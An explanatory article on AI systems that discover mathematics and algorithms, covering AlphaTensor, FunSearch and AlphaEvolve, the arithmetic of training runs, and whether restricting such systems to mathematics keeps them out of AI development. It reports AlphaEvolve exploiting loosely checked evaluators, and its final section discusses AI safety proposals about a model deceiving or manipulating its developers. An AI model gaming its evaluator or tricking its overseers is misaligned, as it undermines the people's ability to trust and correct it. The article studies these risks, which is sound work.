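# Mathematics and algorithm-discovery systems that speed up AI training

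## What AI training computes, and where a better algorithm can save

A discovery system is an AI system that searches for mathematical objects or algorithms and scores each candidate automatically. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the three best-known examples. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, FunSearch evolves short programs that construct mathematical objects, and AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of code. Some of their results are new mathematics, and others make AI cheaper to develop. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, reports a 1% cut in the training time of Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve runs.

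That 1% matters to anyone who wants AI to help with mathematics or science without speeding up AI development. One way to attempt this is a restricted system, an AI system whose builders deliberately limit what it knows, which problems it gets, or what it can act on. Whether such limits keep a system from contributing to AI progress depends first on which computations take up the time in a training run.

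### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model is a large collection of numbers called parameters, most of them stored in matrices (rectangular tables). Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each using a batch of text split into tokens (words and word fragments). In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the prediction errors to calculate how each parameter should change. A short optimizer phase then updates the parameters.

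Both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications. For a single layer, *Winner-Take-All Column Row Sampling for Memory Efficient Adaptation of Language Model* (2023) gives three equations. With H for the layer's inputs, W for its parameters and Z for its outputs, they are:

- forward: Z = H × W
- backward, for the inputs: ∇H = ∇Z × Wᵀ
- backward, for the parameters: ∇W = Hᵀ × ∇Z

The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the rate at which the error changes with a given number, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it uses two matrix products per layer instead of one.

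A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers, uses FLOPs for a count and FLOP/s for a rate. The distinction matters because a better algorithm lowers the count, while a better chip raises the rate. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix with the schoolbook method takes about 2MNK FLOPs, because the result has M × N entries and each takes about K multiplications and K additions.

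*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the usual rule of thumb by the same reasoning. Each parameter requires two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, so training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, adds a term that grows with the length of the text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs before attention. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, so 10,000 of them running at peak would finish in about a week.

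They never run at peak. Utilization is the share of the hardware's peak speed that ends up as useful model arithmetic:

utilization = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) / peak FLOP/s

Meta reached 38–43% utilization when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, a figure that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses to convert operation counts into chip-hours. In a review of a group of large internal clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own pretraining run, gives 21% in steady operation and 18% when warm-up after restarts is included. Measurements can also be wrong. One 288-chip job in the NVIDIA review reported 54% where the hardware counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's FLOPs. The hypothetical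 run above takes two and a half weeks at 40% utilization and five weeks at 20%, so doubling utilization saves as much as halving the arithmetic would.

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) timed every routine while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight AMD chips. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of the forward and backward time, although they account for nearly all of the FLOPs. That figure leaves out attention, which was timed separately and contains matrix products of its own. Older measurements are similar or higher, at over 60% in *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) and up to 84% for three smaller networks in *Efficient N:M Sparse DNN Training Using Algorithm, Architecture, and Dataflow Co-Design* (2023). Much of the remaining time goes to steps that do little arithmetic but move a lot of data. *RPEG* (2026),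 for instance, models normalization and simple additions as limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data.

The biggest gap that Kurzynski and colleagues found between theoretical and actual speed came from the chips lowering their clock speed to manage power, not from the mathematics. A newer version of the library that spreads the model across the chips raised the average clock speed by 20 to 25% at nearly the same power draw, which they tentatively attribute to steadier memory use. Their test covered a single machine. Large clusters have further losses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the loss from communication between chips at 10–15% with only 64 chips.

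### From the mathematics to the electricity bill

It helps to think of the cost of training as passing through six layers, any of which can hold a saving.

- The algorithm fixes how many operations the run needs. This includes the model's architecture and the training recipe, and also the procedure for multiplying two matrices. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, scores FLOPs per token as an objective of its own, on the ground that fewer FLOPs cut training computation "independently of hardware and implementation speed".
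- A kernel is a small, heavily used routine that runs one operation on a chip. It cuts a large matrix product into tiles that fit the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Matrices that do not divide evenly into tiles leave the chip multiplying padding. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2–3% wasted operations for large, well-aligned matrices and sometimes over 50% for small ones.
- The compiler translates the developer's code into chip instructions and decides their order and their use of memory.
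- The chip sets the peak rate. On the H100, the units that do nothing but matrix multiplication deliver 16 times as many FLOPs per cycle as the general-purpose ones. Google's equivalent, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, is basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to fast memory, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* puts it.
- The cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A bad assignment strands resources: a machine with no memory left cannot take another job even if its processors are idle. Placement matters as well. On a 512-chip cluster, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job at random can slow it by a factor of two or three through network congestion.
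- The building supplies power and cooling. Improvements there lower the cost of running the same chips.

AlphaEvolve has worked on five of these layers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes results for a matrix-multiplication kernel, compiler output, a circuit inside a TPU and Google's cluster scheduler, Borg. The system also found new matrix multiplication schemes, which belong to the algorithm layer. However, the matrix units on NVIDIA's chips execute a fixed instruction, D = A × B + C, on small tiles. A scheme with fewer multiplications saves time only if someone can write a kernel that keeps those units as busy as the schoolbook method does.

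### Amdahl's law

A large saving in one layer can be a small saving overall. Amdahl's law gives the size. If a part of a job takes a share p of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a part that accounts for 20% of the time becomes twice as fast, then p = 0.2 and s = 2. The overall speedup S is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the job takes 10% less time. Even if that part took no time, the job would take only 20% less time.

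Because p is a share of time, counting FLOPs instead will mislead. Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all of the operations in training but, in the Llama 3 measurement, only about 60% of the forward and backward time. The formula also assumes that the parts run one after another, but in training they often overlap, with chips exchanging data while they compute. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists arithmetic speed, the bandwidth for moving data, and total memory as three limits on any computation. When data movement is the limit, a faster kernel mostly increases the chip's idle time.

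Improvements to the scheduler or the data center building mostly avoid this limit because they affect nearly all the work, so p is close to 1. By Google's own measurements, the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across its fleet. That percentage is small compared with doubling a kernel's speed, but it applies to every job, including AI training.

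### Effective compute

Researchers who track AI progress combine the layers into one quantity. Effective compute is the useful training work that a developer gets from given hardware, after gains in software, algorithms and utilization. A rough way to write it is

effective compute = peak FLOP/s × time × utilization × algorithmic gain

where the algorithmic gain is the number of FLOPs an older method would have needed for each FLOP of the new one.

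OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the computation needed to train 2018 models with the computation needed to scale up 2012 methods until they matched. It estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold over those six years. Raw computation grew 300,000-fold, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25. Later papers estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months for image recognition (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022) and about every eight months for language models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024).

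The computer vision estimate includes better kernel libraries and compilers, so at least some of these figures already count results like AlphaEvolve's as "algorithmic progress". Algorithmic progress also overlaps with utilization, because the standard utilization formula uses a model's schoolbook operation count regardless of how many operations the chip performs. A fast matrix multiplication scheme in production would therefore show up as higher utilization.

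A single figure for algorithmic progress obscures how much gains vary by algorithm and by the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models now use, and most of the rest to training on more data per parameter. The same analysis suggests that a decade of progress might amount to a factor of 20 for very small runs, compared with 22,000 in a well-known estimate for large runs. A faster kernel looks much more like one of the many small gains than like the transformer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute does not distinguish between making existing AI capabilities cheaper and expanding what AI can do.

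### Three senses of contribution

That last distinction matters for what "contributing to AI progress" means. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two of its senses. The access effect is that the same performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. In the paper's framework, one function converts dollars into operations and another converts operations into performance. Improving either function produces both effects.

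Developers can usually use an efficiency gain either to cut the cost of training or to train a better model. A laboratory that saves 1% on a run can keep the money or train for 1% longer. Developers seem to mostly choose more training. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the computation in the largest training runs about every six months since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with laboratories keeping the savings.

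A third sense is faster research, which can happen without saving any compute. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from several months of engineering to days. The company's announcement gives "weeks" instead of months, and both accounts come from the company itself. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a similar change for cache replacement, the rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory, where a task that had taken people months took two days. Utilization figures don't capture this kind of gain, and estimates of effective compute reflect it only indirectly, once the resulting improvements arrive sooner.

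### Three kinds of restriction

Builders can restrict a system's knowledge, for example by training it on mathematics alone, without programming, chip design or machine learning. AlphaTensor comes close to this, since it specialized in matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve is at the other extreme because it relies on general-purpose Gemini models.

They can also restrict it by choosing which problems it gets. A discovery system needs an evaluator, the program that scores each candidate, and a person normally supplies it. AlphaEvolve's user writes a function that takes a proposed solution and returns one or more numbers to maximize. Whoever writes the evaluators decides what the system works on. The same general system looked for sphere arrangements in 11 dimensions and for faster Gemini kernels, and the two searches differed mainly in the evaluator and the starting code.

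The remaining option is to restrict what the system's output can affect. The scheduling rule for Borg only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. The kernel work changed how the software cuts matrices into tiles, but not the multiplication itself. TPU designers checked the circuit change before accepting it. These limits protect against wrong answers, but they still allowed a 0.7% gain across Google's fleet and a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. An output restriction meant to keep a system out of AI development would have to be quite different.

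A system restricted in any of these ways would almost certainly still contribute by making training cheaper, producing a better model for the same money, or speeding up research, since any tool that saves an AI researcher an afternoon does the last of these. The question worth arguing about is whether a restriction reduces the contribution by enough to justify the useful results lost.

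## How AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

All three systems repeat a cycle in which a neural network proposes a candidate, an evaluator scores it, and the score influences the network's next proposals. They differ in the kind of candidate they propose and in how much the network has learned beyond the problem it is solving. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve have both worked on fast matrix multiplication, so this section begins with the mathematics of that problem.

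### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, with product C. Number the entries of each row by row, so that a₁ and a₂ form the top row of A. The schoolbook method is:

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

That takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications. His method first forms seven products:

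- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

It then combines them by addition and subtraction:

- c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₃ = m₂ + m₄
- c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Expanding any line shows that it is correct. For c₂, the sum m₃ + m₅ is a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄, and the two middle terms cancel to leave a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

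Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. It becomes worthwhile when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying two large matrices takes far more operations than adding them. The method still works for matrix entries because it keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right in every product, and order matters when multiplying matrices. Applying the method recursively to the seven block products reduces the operation count for N × N matrices from roughly N³ to roughly N^2.81. In general, a scheme that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications gives an exponent of log R / log n. Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, where the schoolbook method needs 64.

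Such schemes are hard to find by hand, but there is a standard way to restate the problem using a tensor, a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. For 2 × 2 matrices, the tensor is a 4 × 4 × 4 table with a 1 at position (i, j, k) if the product aᵢbⱼ appears in cₖ, and a 0 otherwise. Eight of its 64 entries are 1s, one for each schoolbook multiplication.

Now take three vectors of four numbers each, u, v and w, and fill another 4 × 4 × 4 table with the products uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. A table of this kind is a rank-one tensor, and it corresponds to exactly one multiplication:

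m = (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + u₃a₃ + u₄a₄) × (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₃b₃ + v₄b₄)

The vectors u and v determine which entries of A and B go into the two sums, and w determines how much of m goes into each output. Multiplying an entry by a fixed coefficient such as −1 or 2 doesn't count as a multiplication, since additions can replace it. So if R rank-one tensors add up to the matrix multiplication tensor, they describe an algorithm with R multiplications. The smallest possible R is the tensor's rank.

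Strassen's m₁ has u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1). Its table contains eight 1s, two of them in the right place. Strassen's other six terms cancel the six misplaced 1s and add the six missing ones.

Checking a proposed decomposition only requires adding up its terms and comparing the sum with the target. Finding a short one is much harder. According to Novikov and colleagues, the minimum number of multiplications is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known scheme uses 23 and the schoolbook method uses 27. Automatic search is well suited to problems like this, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

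### AlphaTensor

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search into a single-player game called TensorGame. The game starts with the matrix multiplication tensor. In each move, the player picks three vectors u, v and w and subtracts the rank-one tensor they form from the current tensor. The aim is to reach a tensor of zeros in as few moves as possible.

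The player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves before reaching zero also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of terms the leftover tensor still needs, so the player gains nothing by stalling. The moves of a game that reaches zero add up to the original tensor, so every such game gives a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. The vectors contain only whole numbers from a small set, such as −2 to 2. This avoids rounding errors but rules out any algorithm that needs other coefficients.

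Most interesting cases offer more than 10¹² possible moves per turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor handles this with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for board games. A neural network takes the current tensor and the most recent moves as input, samples promising next moves, and estimates how the game will end.

A tree search then plays out many simulated continuations. From a position s, each simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

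Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(s,a) × √(total visits from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the move's estimated value from earlier simulations, π(s,a) is its share of the network's proposals, N(s,a) is how many times the search has tried it, and c(s) sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore tends to try a move if it has done well, or if the network proposed it often and the search has hardly tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the figures for every move along the path. AlphaTensor then plays one of the moves that the simulations visited most. The team deliberately made the estimates optimistic because it needed one excellent game rather than a good average.

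The network trains on its own finished games and on synthetic examples. Decomposing a given tensor is hard, but picking random vectors and adding up the resulting terms easily produces a tensor with a known decomposition. Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million of these pairs. The random tensors have different properties from matrix multiplication tensors, yet training on both kinds worked much better than training on either alone. AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. Changing coordinates alters the numbers in a tensor but not its rank, so a solution in any of these systems converts back into an ordinary algorithm.

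A single AlphaTensor network learned to find multiplication algorithms for all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. Training took about a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 processes playing games on TPUs.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. It holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used with the floating-point numbers in a training run. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, compared with 80 for the previous record and 100 for the schoolbook method. Combining small schemes into larger ones improved the records for more than 70 matrix sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

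AlphaTensor also found over 14,000 nonequivalent schemes for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known only Strassen's. It also found ways to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal) by a vector, and its solutions for small sizes followed a pattern. The researchers extended the pattern to every size and proved that the resulting method works. The method uses about half as many multiplications as earlier ones.

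With a small change to its reward, AlphaTensor could search for algorithms suited to a particular chip. The reward included each algorithm's measured running time on that chip, which was the only information the system had about the hardware.

### FunSearch

FunSearch replaced the purpose-built network with an off-the-shelf language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without training it further on their problems (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). Each candidate is a short Python function that builds a solution.

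FunSearch's main example was the cap set problem. A cap set in n dimensions is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. Equivalently, if each list is a point, no three points lie on a line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, a brute-force search would face about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities.

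The researchers wrote a skeleton program that builds a cap set greedily. It repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch could rewrite only the function that assigns priorities, which at the start gave every point the same one. The search then went as follows:

1. Choose one of several separate populations of programs, called islands, and draw two programs from it, favoring programs that score well and are short.
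2. Paste both into a prompt, the weaker as version 0 and the stronger as version 1, followed by the empty heading of a version 2.
3. Let the language model write version 2.
4. Run the new program. Throw it out if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise score it by the size of its cap set.
5. Add it to the same island.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Separate islands keep the search from settling too early on one idea.

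Selection within an island uses a standard formula. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score. A high T spreads the choice widely, and a low T concentrates it on the best groups. T falls as an island accumulates programs and periodically resets, so the search alternates between exploring and refining.

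With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. Because the result was a program rather than a list of points, the researchers could read it, simplify it and work out a construction by hand.

Reading the code helped more on a related question, how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. This growth rate is called the capacity, and FunSearch raised its best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the best function treated the coordinates symmetrically in four groups of three. They restricted the search to solutions with that kind of symmetry, which made it much smaller, and raised the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still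 much higher, at 2.756.

FunSearch also searched for rules for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin at once, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. Starting from best fit, FunSearch evolved a rule that uses a bin only if the item fills it almost completely and otherwise prefers a bin with more space left over. This avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. On the largest of four standard datasets, the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 4.94% to 2.47%, although FunSearch had trained only on instances of the smallest size. On a simulated dataset of 100,000 items, the excess fell from 3.79% to 0.03%. Assigning jobs to machines in a data center is a more complicated version of the same problem.

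### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps the basic design and removes most of the limits. Besides the evaluator, the user supplies a complete starting program, which can be trivial, and marks the parts of the code that may change. In each iteration, the system takes a parent program from a database, with several others as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user wants to include, such as equations or whole papers. The prompt can also include instructions that the language model wrote and that evolve alongside the programs. The model replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the existing code and gives a replacement.

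In the original version of AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Evaluators run each edited program on easy tests first and drop weak programs before the tests that need more compute. The rest go into the database with their scores. The database combines FunSearch's islands with a method that keeps the best program of each type, so an unusual approach can stay in the database even if it doesn't yet have the highest score.

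Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems directly:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better model | None | Better results |
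| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Objectives | One | Several at once |

The evaluation row matters most for AI development. Twenty minutes on one CPU is too little to test a serious change to how a neural network trains. With hours on AI chips, the evaluator can train a model and measure how well it performs. Novikov and colleagues list this among the possible uses, and they give an example prompt for improving an image classifier.

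For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for schemes, whereas AlphaTensor searched for them directly. The starting program was a standard optimizer that adjusts the numbers in u, v and w until the terms add up to the target tensor. The evaluator scored each new version on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that from different random starts. It rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer so that a successful scheme was exact. The example published in detail needed 15 successive edits, several of them ordinary machine-learning techniques.

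One of these programs found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Outside modular arithmetic, the best scheme that could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices had needed 49 for 56 years. Some methods used fewer, but they don't work when the matrix entries are themselves blocks. The new scheme saves about 2% of the multiplications at each level of recursion, which lowers the exponent of the operation count from 2.81 to 2.79. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version with only rational coefficients.

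According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38, which leaves two where it fell short. In a typical improvement, it reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix from 93 to 90.

The team also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal. Most of the improvements were small. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the record was 592, and it lowered a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A few were larger, such as an increase from 1.1446 to 1.1584 in a problem about sums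 and differences of sets.

For these problems too, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved search programs. Each program started from the best construction so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little compute. The best early programs tended to make large changes, while later ones specialized in fine adjustments.

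*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 67 problems. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, also asked for programs that work for every size of a problem, and scored them on many sizes. Some of these results led to new mathematics. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another Google system proved that it works, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. On one of the simpler problems, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars.

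In the same study, when an evaluator checked a condition only approximately, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gap instead of solving the problem. Users who were experts in a problem always did much better than those who weren't. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve found the best known construction only after the researchers told it what size was possible. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that no one had taken the time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

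### What the programs gain from evolution

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the evolutionary search. In Google DeepMind's tests, removing any one of the evolution, the background in the prompt or the stronger language model made the results clearly worse. Because AlphaEvolve is closed, outside researchers have since tested open imitations, with more mixed results.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one of these imitations, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method asks the language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither selects programs by score along the way. With $20 per problem, the independent method matched or beat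 ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the batch method did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, however, it reached only 438, against AlphaEvolve's 593.

How people set up the problem made a large difference. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with an expert prompt but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

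The search method still matters to some degree. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) compares a more sophisticated sampler with the same two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. With 5,000 samples each, the more sophisticated sampler came first or tied for first on all nine.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems and classified every edit. The most common type of edit was tuning numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but had about 1.5 times the odds of improving the score. Around 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in nearly all runs.

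They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a conventional optimizer, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the full run. This suggests that useful new structure often appears early, and that much of the later progress is tuning that conventional optimizers can do. The finding may not hold for AlphaEvolve, because each run in the study stopped after 100 steps, while AlphaEvolve typically draws thousands of samples from its language models. Still, it suggests that the language model and the problem's formulation matter more than the evolutionary search.

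Formulating the problem can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering constraints that they hadn't thought to state. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the most time-consuming task was adjusting the evaluator until it rewarded what the mathematicians wanted. The work required probably depends on whether the problem has an obvious number to maximize, as sphere packing does and questions in abstract algebra usually don't.

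### Which system is the narrowest

AlphaTensor is the narrowest of the three. It trained from scratch on tensors alone, so it has no knowledge of language, programming or chips, and it accepts only problems expressed as tensors of limited size.

FunSearch is more general than AlphaTensor and less general than AlphaEvolve. It can work on any problem with a fast evaluator and a skeleton in which one short function makes the important decisions, which covers a good part of combinatorics and some practical scheduling. Novikov and colleagues describe FunSearch's language models as trained only on code, but the original paper describes its model, Codey, as a general Google language model, PaLM 2, with extra training on code. Either way, the model's knowledge beyond code seems to have played a small part. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see the model mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with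 the occasional interesting idea, and found that the exact choice of model made little difference.

AlphaEvolve is the broadest of the three systems because it draws on what Gemini learned in training and can edit any code that a program can score. It is also the easiest to apply to a new problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that systems of this type do not train on the problem they are solving. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only a new evaluator and starting program, whereas AlphaTensor would need at least a new reward and probably another week of training.

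Three years after AlphaTensor, the more general AlphaEvolve was setting records on the same problem, matrix multiplication, although AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme still beats AlphaEvolve's 48 in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaTensor works only on matrix multiplication, but that narrow focus is still relevant to AI because the operation takes up most of the time in a training run.

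## The case that a system restricted to mathematics can stay out of AI development

One argument is that a system like AlphaTensor might stay out of AI development because it has no information about AI. Another is that discovery systems do contribute to AI, but too little to matter. Few people have set out either argument in full. The first draws on AI safety proposals that were mostly meant to address other dangers, and the second on scattered comments about AlphaEvolve.

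### The argument from ignorance

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes STEM AI, the proposal closest to a mathematics-only system. Under this proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which inspect the model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects.

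The aim is to keep the model from learning how people think, because a system that understands human behavior in detail could use what it knows to trick its developers. Hubinger expects a system without that knowledge to be much less able to do so. He thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably still develop goals that conflict with people's, so developers would need the transparency tools as well. He also thinks STEM AI could bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, because it might solve problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology.

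Hubinger considers it a drawback of STEM AI that it could speed up AI development. Technology the model produces could make advanced AI "much easier" to build without making it more likely to do what people want. Developers also couldn't use the model to make later AI systems safer, because that work requires thinking about people. He suggests using the model for applications that might help with safety, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer, but he is unsure that this would work.

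He also points out that a model that works only on its assigned problems could still create other models that work on other things. Designing a learning algorithm is an abstract mathematical problem, so the description of STEM AI doesn't clearly rule it out.

Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the case against modeling humans. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. People check the design before building it, but they can judge only whether it looks good. If the AI knows nothing about what people approve of, a design that looks good is probably good. If it does know, it may have found a design that merely looks good.

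Kumar and Garrabrant list several other dangers, but speeding up AI development isn't one of them. A bug that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal is worse if the goal concerns human welfare than if it concerns puzzles. An AI that understands people can manipulate them, and a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Still, one part of their reasoning applies to AI development, and it is probably the best version of the argument. A system that has no information about neural networks can't tailor its results to building them, so it can help AI developers only by coincidence. If useful coincidences are rare, withholding that information removes most of the system's contribution, though not all of it.

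Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of people and still use it. Someone has to turn each useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people, and even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever designed them. Keeping a system ignorant of AI development is similarly hard. AlphaTensor's builders gave it some information about a particular chip when they rewarded it for running time on that chip.

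A more ambitious restriction would make a broadly knowledgeable system ignorant of one subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, describes a hypothetical limitation of this kind in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), an article for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. It would keep an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or let it model that part only crudely. He wanted to stop an AI from modeling human minds, and he also mentions distant alien civilizations and superintelligences. AI development isn't among his examples.

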